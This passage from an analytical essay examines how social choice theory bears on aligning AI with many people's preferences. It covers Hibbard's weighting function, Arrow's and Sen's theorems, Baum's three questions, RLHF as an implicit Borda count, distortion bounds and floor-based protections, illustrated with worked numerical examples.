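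Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tried this in five online studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus, in fields of very different quality. The other three members were really computer programs. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help those with the poorest fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others chose behind the veil, without knowing.

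In four of the studies, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 2.2 to 9.3. The effect appeared even when participants knew their companions were programs. It was not significant in the fifth study, which labelled the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B".

Participants then imagined another round in a new field. In the second study, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66 per cent of the people who had chosen behind the veil kept to that choice when it would cost them money, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position from the start. People who had chosen the biggest harvest mostly abandoned that choice when it no longer benefited them, whether or not they had made it behind the veil.

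The studies also bear on the coin toss. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. Fear of ending up in the worst field therefore seems to have had little influence on their choices. But participants wrote their explanations after choosing, so these may be no more reliable than the explanations given by the men with the photographs.

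*Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that some other experiments with the veil have found no effect, but that where there is one, people behind the veil tend to choose more generously. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and neither was a compromise like Hibbard's. When the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer let groups discuss several principles for distributing income, the favourite was to maximise total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off.

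Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated that experiment with groups of AI agents. The AI groups favoured the same principle as the human groups and agreed on it more often, though their judgements depended on the language model and on the language of the agents' descriptions. In the example here, a minimum rating of 0.4 would rule out X and select Y, while a minimum of 0.2 would allow X.

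Moore and colleagues found that people also like the Nash product. They asked participants to pick the best compromise between three equally sized groups. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for one group and 101 dollars for each of the others, while another cut it by 51 dollars for all three. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, but the second has the larger product. Across scenarios where the proposal with the largest sum was not the one with the largest product, participants strongly preferred the one with the largest product.

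This supports a concave rule for sharing out money, waiting times or years of life, but it is weaker evidence for applying one to ratings. A second 50 dollars is usually worth less to someone than the first, so even somebody who only wants to maximise total satisfaction has a reason to share money evenly. A good rating would already reflect this, so applying f to it gives the worse-off a further advantage, which needs its own justification.

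### Majorities and malicious wishes

Hibbard also defends f as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. Suppose that in one future everyone gives a rating of 0.8, and in another a majority oppresses a minority, with the majority at 1 and the minority at 0. The oppressive future has the higher plain average if the minority is smaller than 20 per cent of the population. Taking the square root of each rating before averaging lowers that threshold to about 10.6 per cent, which still leaves smaller minorities unprotected, whereas maximin would protect even a minority of one.

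The function also doesn't account for why people are dissatisfied. Someone who rates the present at 0.1 because a group they hate is prospering gets the same extra weight as someone who gives that rating because they are ill or hungry. Maximin could be worse, since the AI would serve the person who hates the group first if nobody was less satisfied.

Hibbard suggested "semantic surgery" to Muehlhauser in 2012, but the book relies instead on f and on the good sense of the general population. He thinks that good sense is arguably more trustworthy than rules that a few people would have to interpret. He concedes that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that American slavery continued long after the constitution was adopted. He also expects that an AI that reduced poverty and improved education would make people's values more favourable to the common good, but this would happen only after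 the AI had started acting on people's current values.

Hibbard was blunter by 2019, when he described the function as an answer to both majority tyranny and evil intentions but called it "a hack" and said there seemed to be no good theoretical answers. His verdict is fair. The function reduces the danger from majorities, but by an amount that depends on an arbitrary choice of curve, and it doesn't distinguish malicious wishes from others.

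### Weights for owners

A company that builds an AI may have no wish to count everyone equally. In chapter 10, Hibbard writes down what it might use instead, equation 10.2:

u(h′, z′, hₓ) = Σ c(d) · u_d(hₓ)(h_d(z′))

Here c(d) is person d's weight, and the weights add up to 1. They could be proportional to the number of shares each person owns, and people who own none could be left off the list. In the extreme case, one person has all the weight.

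Suppose Chen owns 90 per cent of the shares and Ana and Ben own 5 per cent each. X then scores 0.275, Y 0.485 and Z 0.5, so the AI chooses Z, Chen's favourite. If Ana and Ben split the remainder evenly, Y overtakes X once Chen has more than 37.5 per cent, and Z overtakes Y at about 86 per cent. Maximin also chose Z, but only because Chen is the least satisfied person in both X and Y. If Ana held the 90 per cent, X would win easily. Harsanyi's theorem does not rule out such weights.

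Hibbard warns that unequal weights will create extreme inequality. He expects that people will be able to buy greater intelligence, for their machines and eventually for their own brains, and use it to become even richer. An AI that served a few owners would serve them better if it knew more about everyone else, so it would also have reason to watch other people unless its owners valued everyone's privacy.

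Hibbard considers a safeguard that resembles the guaranteed minimum in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment. A private AI could estimate everyone's ratings, including those of people with no shares, and avoid any action that would reduce someone's rating too much. But several such AIs would have conflicting goals, and he thinks it may be difficult to enforce limits on all of them while they compete.

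## How social-choice approaches to alignment combine preferences

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Economists and political theorists were working on this problem long before anyone proposed an AI that would serve everybody. Much of the field's fame comes from a proof that at first seems to rule out what Hibbard attempts.

### Arrow's theorem

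In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures could turn individual rankings of some options into one collective ranking. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists:

- The procedure must accept any combination of individual rankings.
- It must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree.
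- No single person's preferences may always prevail.
- The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five when there are at least three options and more than one person. Majority voting, for example, fails the second. Suppose Ana ranks three futures X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Chen ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

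Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to Hibbard's average, because it covers only procedures that take rankings as input. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Hibbard's average does use it. If Chen's original rating of X falls from 0.2 to 0, Y overtakes X even though all three rankings stay the same. If we restate Arrow's conditions for ratings, the plain average meets all of them. Range normalisation fails the fifth condition, because people's ratings of Z affect how it orders X and Y.

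### Why numbers are not enough

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if people supply numerical utilities but nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's. Under the fifth condition, a rule that compares two futures may use only two numbers per person. If we can stretch and shift each person's scale separately, we can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. The rule can therefore use only their order, so Arrow's theorem applies.

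Hibbard's limits of 0 and 1 don't prevent this by themselves. Doubling Chen's ratings gives 0.4 for X, 0.9 for Y and 1.0 for Z, which still fit the scale and describe the same preferences between gambles. But Y now has a higher average than X, 0.833 compared with 0.767. Avoiding Arrow's and Sen's results therefore depends on assuming that a step of 0.1 on the bounded scale means the same from everybody.

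The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains which comparisons other rules need. Maximin compares only people's levels, and a sum compares only the sizes of their gains and losses. A rule like the average of square roots needs both comparisons and a meaningful zero. Suppose everyone squeezed their ratings into the top quarter of the scale, so that 0 became 0.75 and 1 stayed at 1. The plain average would still choose X, and maximin would still choose Z, but the square-root rule would switch from Y to X.

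In 1978 Deschamps and Gevers proved that if utility levels and the sizes of utility changes can be compared across people, but the zero is arbitrary, only two kinds of rule satisfy a handful of further conditions on fairness and consistency. These are leximin and rules that follow the sum of utilities except perhaps in ties. Hibbard's compromise between the average and maximin therefore requires more of people's ratings than either of those rules does alone.

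### Score voting and strategic answers

In Chapter 7, Hibbard argues with Rawls but doesn't discuss Arrow or Sen. His rule closely resembles score voting, in which voters give each candidate a number within fixed limits and the highest average wins. Hibbard himself compares the scheme with democracy, but notes that a model stands in for each voter and that the AI, not the voter, predicts what each choice will lead to.

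Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, any rule for picking a single winner from people's rankings is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter gain by giving a false ranking. Ratings have the same problem, since Ana and Chen could both gain by exaggerating theirs.

Questioning model humans makes lying somewhat harder. A voter can lie once in a polling booth without consequences, but to mislead Hibbard's AI, Chen would have to keep up a pretence for years in front of friends, colleagues and the surrogate agent. Hibbard wants the AI's purpose to be public, however, so people would know that it was observing them and why. An accurate model of Chen could therefore still exaggerate as Chen would. The AI could avoid the problem by reading Chen's values directly from the world model, but Hibbard says nobody knows how to do that.

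Another remedy, proposed by Balinski and Laraki, is to give each option its median grade instead of its average. The medians are 0.9 for X, 0.8 for Y and 0.5 for Z, and Chen can't change the winner by rating X at 0. The drawback is that Chen can't change it even if X really would be a catastrophe for Chen.

### Three questions for the designers

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants an AI to follow society's values must settle whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Even a perfect voting rule would leave the first two undecided. Baum mainly criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI work out what people would want after much more thought and act on that.

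| Question | Hibbard | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views count? | People alive at the start, with parents or guardians answering for young children | Humankind |
| How does the AI measure them? | Models of people as they are now rate possible futures | The AI works out what people would want if they knew more and "had grown up farther together" |
| How does it combine them? | An equal average, adjusted to favour low ratings | A strong, clear preference may outweigh a weak, muddled one that more people hold |

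Neither proposal gives future generations a rating of their own, so their interests count only to the extent that living people care about them. Baum thinks this could be an enormous injustice, since future people may vastly outnumber present ones. Counting more kinds of beings also has dangers. If the members of Hibbard's list admitted AIs that can copy themselves, the copies could soon outvote everyone else.

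The proposals differ most in how they measure people's values. Reflection might remove prejudices and contradictions that Hibbard's AI would reproduce. But whether reflection improves values is itself an ethical question. Baum points out that reflection led David Benatar to conclude that people should stop having children and let humanity die out.

Deciding how much the future should count raises a similar difficulty. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people's measured discount rates ran from −6 per cent a year, at which the future is worth more than the present, to infinity, at which it is worth nothing. Hibbard suggests that designers choose the discount factor themselves instead of measuring people's rates, and set it close to 1 so that long-term consequences count nearly in full.

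Yudkowsky wanted a strong preference among 10 per cent of humanity to be able to defeat a weak one among 60 per cent, and Hibbard's average allows this. If 60 people out of 100 prefer one future by 0.1 and 10 people prefer another by 0.8, the smaller group wins by a total of 8 to 6. Both proposals therefore need a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Both also have trouble with what Baum calls protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything. Two opposed values of infinite strength have no sum, and limiting their strength to 1 misrepresents the people who hold them.

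Baum concludes that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover. Designers can't "let the AI figure it out", because they must first tell it what counts as a correct answer. This doesn't mean that all ways of combining views are equally good, or that Hibbard's is a bad one. But he can't defend equal weights and a bounded scale merely by saying that they leave ethics to the public.

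### Should the AI be unsure?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem may not be a problem for AI systems, since it assumes that different people's preferences can't be compared. He worries about theorems on ranking populations of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations must imply at least one conclusion that most people find repellent. One of these is that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one.

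Such proofs find a cycle of populations in which a strong intuition makes each one better than the last. Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because their intuitions contain the same conflict. He would give a high-stakes AI an uncertain objective, which might assign a 70 per cent probability to A being better than B, or treat the two as incomparable. He also proves that in a cycle of four steps, the AI must give at least one of the four intuitions at least a 25 per cent chance of being wrong.

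This conflicts with Hibbard's argument that an AI with gaps in its preferences may have no basis for a choice. Eckersley replies that it could ask for human supervision or search for an option that is clearly better, though he admits no such strategy is ideal. The example gives his reply some support. X beats Y by 0.700 to 0.683, and only if Chen's unit is worth no more than 1.2 of the others'. An AI that saw a 60 per cent chance of that condition holding could consult people before acting, whereas Hibbard's would choose X. But people can't supervise every close decision, and waiting for them also has consequences.

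### The vote hidden in language-model training

Today's language models learn from human preferences far more crudely than Hibbard imagined. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers pool these choices, fit a reward model that scores each response, and train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When annotators disagree because they want different things, fitting the reward model combines their conflicting preferences, as an election combines votes.

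The voting rule in this election is close to the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda described in the eighteenth century. With three options, the Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last.

| Future | Ana | Ben | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that ordinary preference training implicitly follows this count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The reward model predicts that response y will beat response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores until, for every y,

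average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = share of its comparisons that y wins

The right-hand side is a rescaled Borda count. Three people each compare every future with the two others, so X wins 4 of its 6 comparisons, Y wins 3 and Z wins 2. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so the scores follow the same order as the Borda count, at about 0.47 for X, 0 for Y and −0.47 for Z. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each response separately.

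Borda doesn't require comparing preferences between people, but it ignores how strongly they feel. If Chen's rating of X drops to 0, the points don't change and X still wins, even though Y now has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US government aid. Preference training gives these students too little weight.

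Chen could respond by falsely ranking Y above Z, which would tie Y with X at 4 points. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen argues that strategic voting is beneficial when judged by its effect on people's utilities. It would be beneficial here, because the false ranking reflects some of the strength of feeling that an honest ranking leaves out.

Near-copies also affect the count. Suppose the list includes two slightly worse versions of Y, which everyone ranks just below the original. With five options and 4 points for first place, Y beats X by 9 to 8, though nobody has changed their mind. This matters for language models because they can easily produce many paraphrases of one answer, which could change the count but would not change Hibbard's average.

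Real reward models can do worse than Borda, because one set of parameters has to score every response. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should choose the voting rule openly instead of inheriting one from their training method. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), their reasoning is that disagreement between people is irreducible, so there is no single "true" preference for training to find. This is a good reason to choose a rule openly, but it doesn't establish which rule developers should use.

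### How much comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measured the possible damage in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), whose results Halpern and colleagues restate. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could have achieved, divided by the average utility the chosen policy achieves, in the worst-case population consistent with the comparisons. Every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, as in Hibbard's scheme. Averaging these utilities requires comparing them between people, which the training method avoids.

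Borda can fail severely with the rankings in the example. Ana and Ben might rate X at 0.02, Y at 0.01 and Z at 0, while Chen rates them 0, 0.99 and 1. Borda still chooses X, although Y's average rating is about 25 times X's.

Noise in annotators' answers limits distortion because it reveals how strong their preferences are. The analysis assumes that annotators choose the response they prefer with probability σ(η × gap), where the gap is the difference in utility and η measures how reliable the annotators are. For a gap of 0.2, this probability is 73 per cent if η is 5 and 98 per cent if η is 20. People who hardly care answer almost at random, but they do so less as η rises, so their answers no longer show that their preferences are weak. For large η, the worst-case distortion of standard training, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, is at least about η and at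 most of order η². No method that uses only one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit. It drops the reward model and looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's. In the example it would always choose X, which beats both Y and Z by two votes to one. If the preferences formed a cycle, as in the majority-voting example, it would give each future a one-third chance. It needs no interpersonal comparison, but it can't account for how strongly Chen feels. Its guarantee also assumes that η is the same for everyone, which treats decisive people as if they cared more.

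Better data would help more than a better rule for combining preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose one response three-quarters of the time, while Chen almost always chooses the other. Their pooled votes split evenly, as they would if all three were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues report that collecting two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, can be enough to identify the different types of voter, under some assumptions about the form of their preferences. Developers could then optimise any combination of utilities, though they would still have to decide how to compare different people's utilities.

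### Protecting people who lose the vote

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 for populations with conflicting preferences. The method sorts annotators into types and applies maximin to them, training the model to do as well as possible for the type it serves worst. If Ana and Ben were one type and Chen the other, it would choose Z. The method requires comparing how well off different types are, and it offers little to someone whose views are too unusual to form a type.

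A less drastic approach is to maximise the average without letting anyone fall below a floor. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that this is the same as giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Suppose nobody's expected rating may be lower than 0.4 and the AI may choose by lottery. The best lottery gives X a 20 per cent chance and Y an 80 per cent chance, which is also optimal if Chen's ratings count 1.2 times as much as anyone else's. Raising the floor as high as possible produces maximin.

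The same paper examines rules under which nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. The simplest, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and chooses that person's favourite option. It would choose X with probability two-thirds and Z with probability one-third, for an average utility of 0.633. It doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, but it would never choose the compromise, Y, because Y is nobody's favourite. In theory, it can lose an unlimited amount of utility, for example when a few people care intensely and the majority mildly prefers the opposite.

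Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these rules on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the options. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable utility, because the worst case did not arise in their data. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses did worse than if the model had chosen at random. This happened under random dictatorship and standard training, and even when the model maximised total utility.

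Floors prevented such harm but lowered average utility, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's. Maximising the average above a floor requires a common unit of utility, but guaranteeing that nobody does worse than under random choice does not, because that guarantee can be checked using each person's own utilities.
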